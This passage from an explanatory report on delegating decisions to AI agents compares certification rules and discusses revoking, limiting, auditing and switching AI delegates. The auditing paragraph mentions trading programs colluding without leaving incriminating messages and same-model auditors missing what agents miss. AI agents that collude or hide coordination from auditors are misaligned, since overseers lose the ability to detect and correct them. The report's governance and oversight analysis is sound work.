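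| | Ideal | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's investment | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Agent maker's investment | 1.89 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Platform's investment | 2.35 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Expected cost of risk | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| Benefit lost compared with the ideal | none | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

Certification does best because makers must invest heavily to pass, but the standard must be neither too lax nor too strict. Certification beat both other rules over only about a sixth of the range that Zhang and Xu tried. The best standard would require makers to invest more than they would choose to, so they might need subsidies or lower fees.

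Risk hardly matters in this model. Even an agent whose maker invested nothing would cause expected harm of only 0.15, compared with total output of around 10. In a version resembling online shopping, extra investment produced gains of $3.73 billion a year, while lower risk produced only $0.05 billion. The model is therefore useful for analysing disputes between shops and shopping agents, but it is little help with rare disasters.

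Whoever writes the standard would also gain power. Zhang and Xu warn that a costly or secret standard could keep out new competitors, and they want published rules and a right of appeal. FICO's long hold on the American mortgage market is a reason to take the warning seriously.

### Revoking, limiting, auditing and switching

Being able to dismiss an AI delegate at any time is valuable only if someone else can do its job. Pension funds could abandon portfolio insurance in an afternoon because their managers still knew how to trade. A company that has let AI run its purchasing for ten years may have no staff who can take over. A company could keep some staff in practice by giving them a random sample of the decisions, as the car-loan company did with its applications from 2013. It could also use the sample to check whether the AI was still better, though it would lose money on every case that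 people handled worse.

Limits are more dependable, because they work even if nobody is paying attention. But they have to be built into the software that carries out the decision, and Knight's $2 million limit wasn't. Limits on each agent also do little when many agents sell at the same time, as the quant funds did in August 2007.

Software keeps better records for an audit than people do, but the number of records makes them hard to review. If AI has to read them, an auditor that runs on the same model as the agent may miss the same things the agent does, so the company should at least use a different model. Auditors who look for collusion among trading programs won't find incriminating messages, so they would have to test the programs' behaviour, for example by checking how they respond when one of them trades more aggressively.

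Being able to switch providers protects customers from high prices and bad terms, especially if they can take their instructions and records with them. It protects them less from a fault that all the providers share, such as an error in the credit score that both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac relied on. If two or three companies supply most of the capable models, switching from one to another may change little for the customer.

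All four safeguards help a single saver or company control its own delegate. They do less about the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a company that stops using its AI may lose business to rivals that keep theirs. Only a rule that binds all competitors at once removes that disadvantage, as a trading halt does by stopping every investor together. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several such measures, including required human oversight and higher taxes on income from AI, but write that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.
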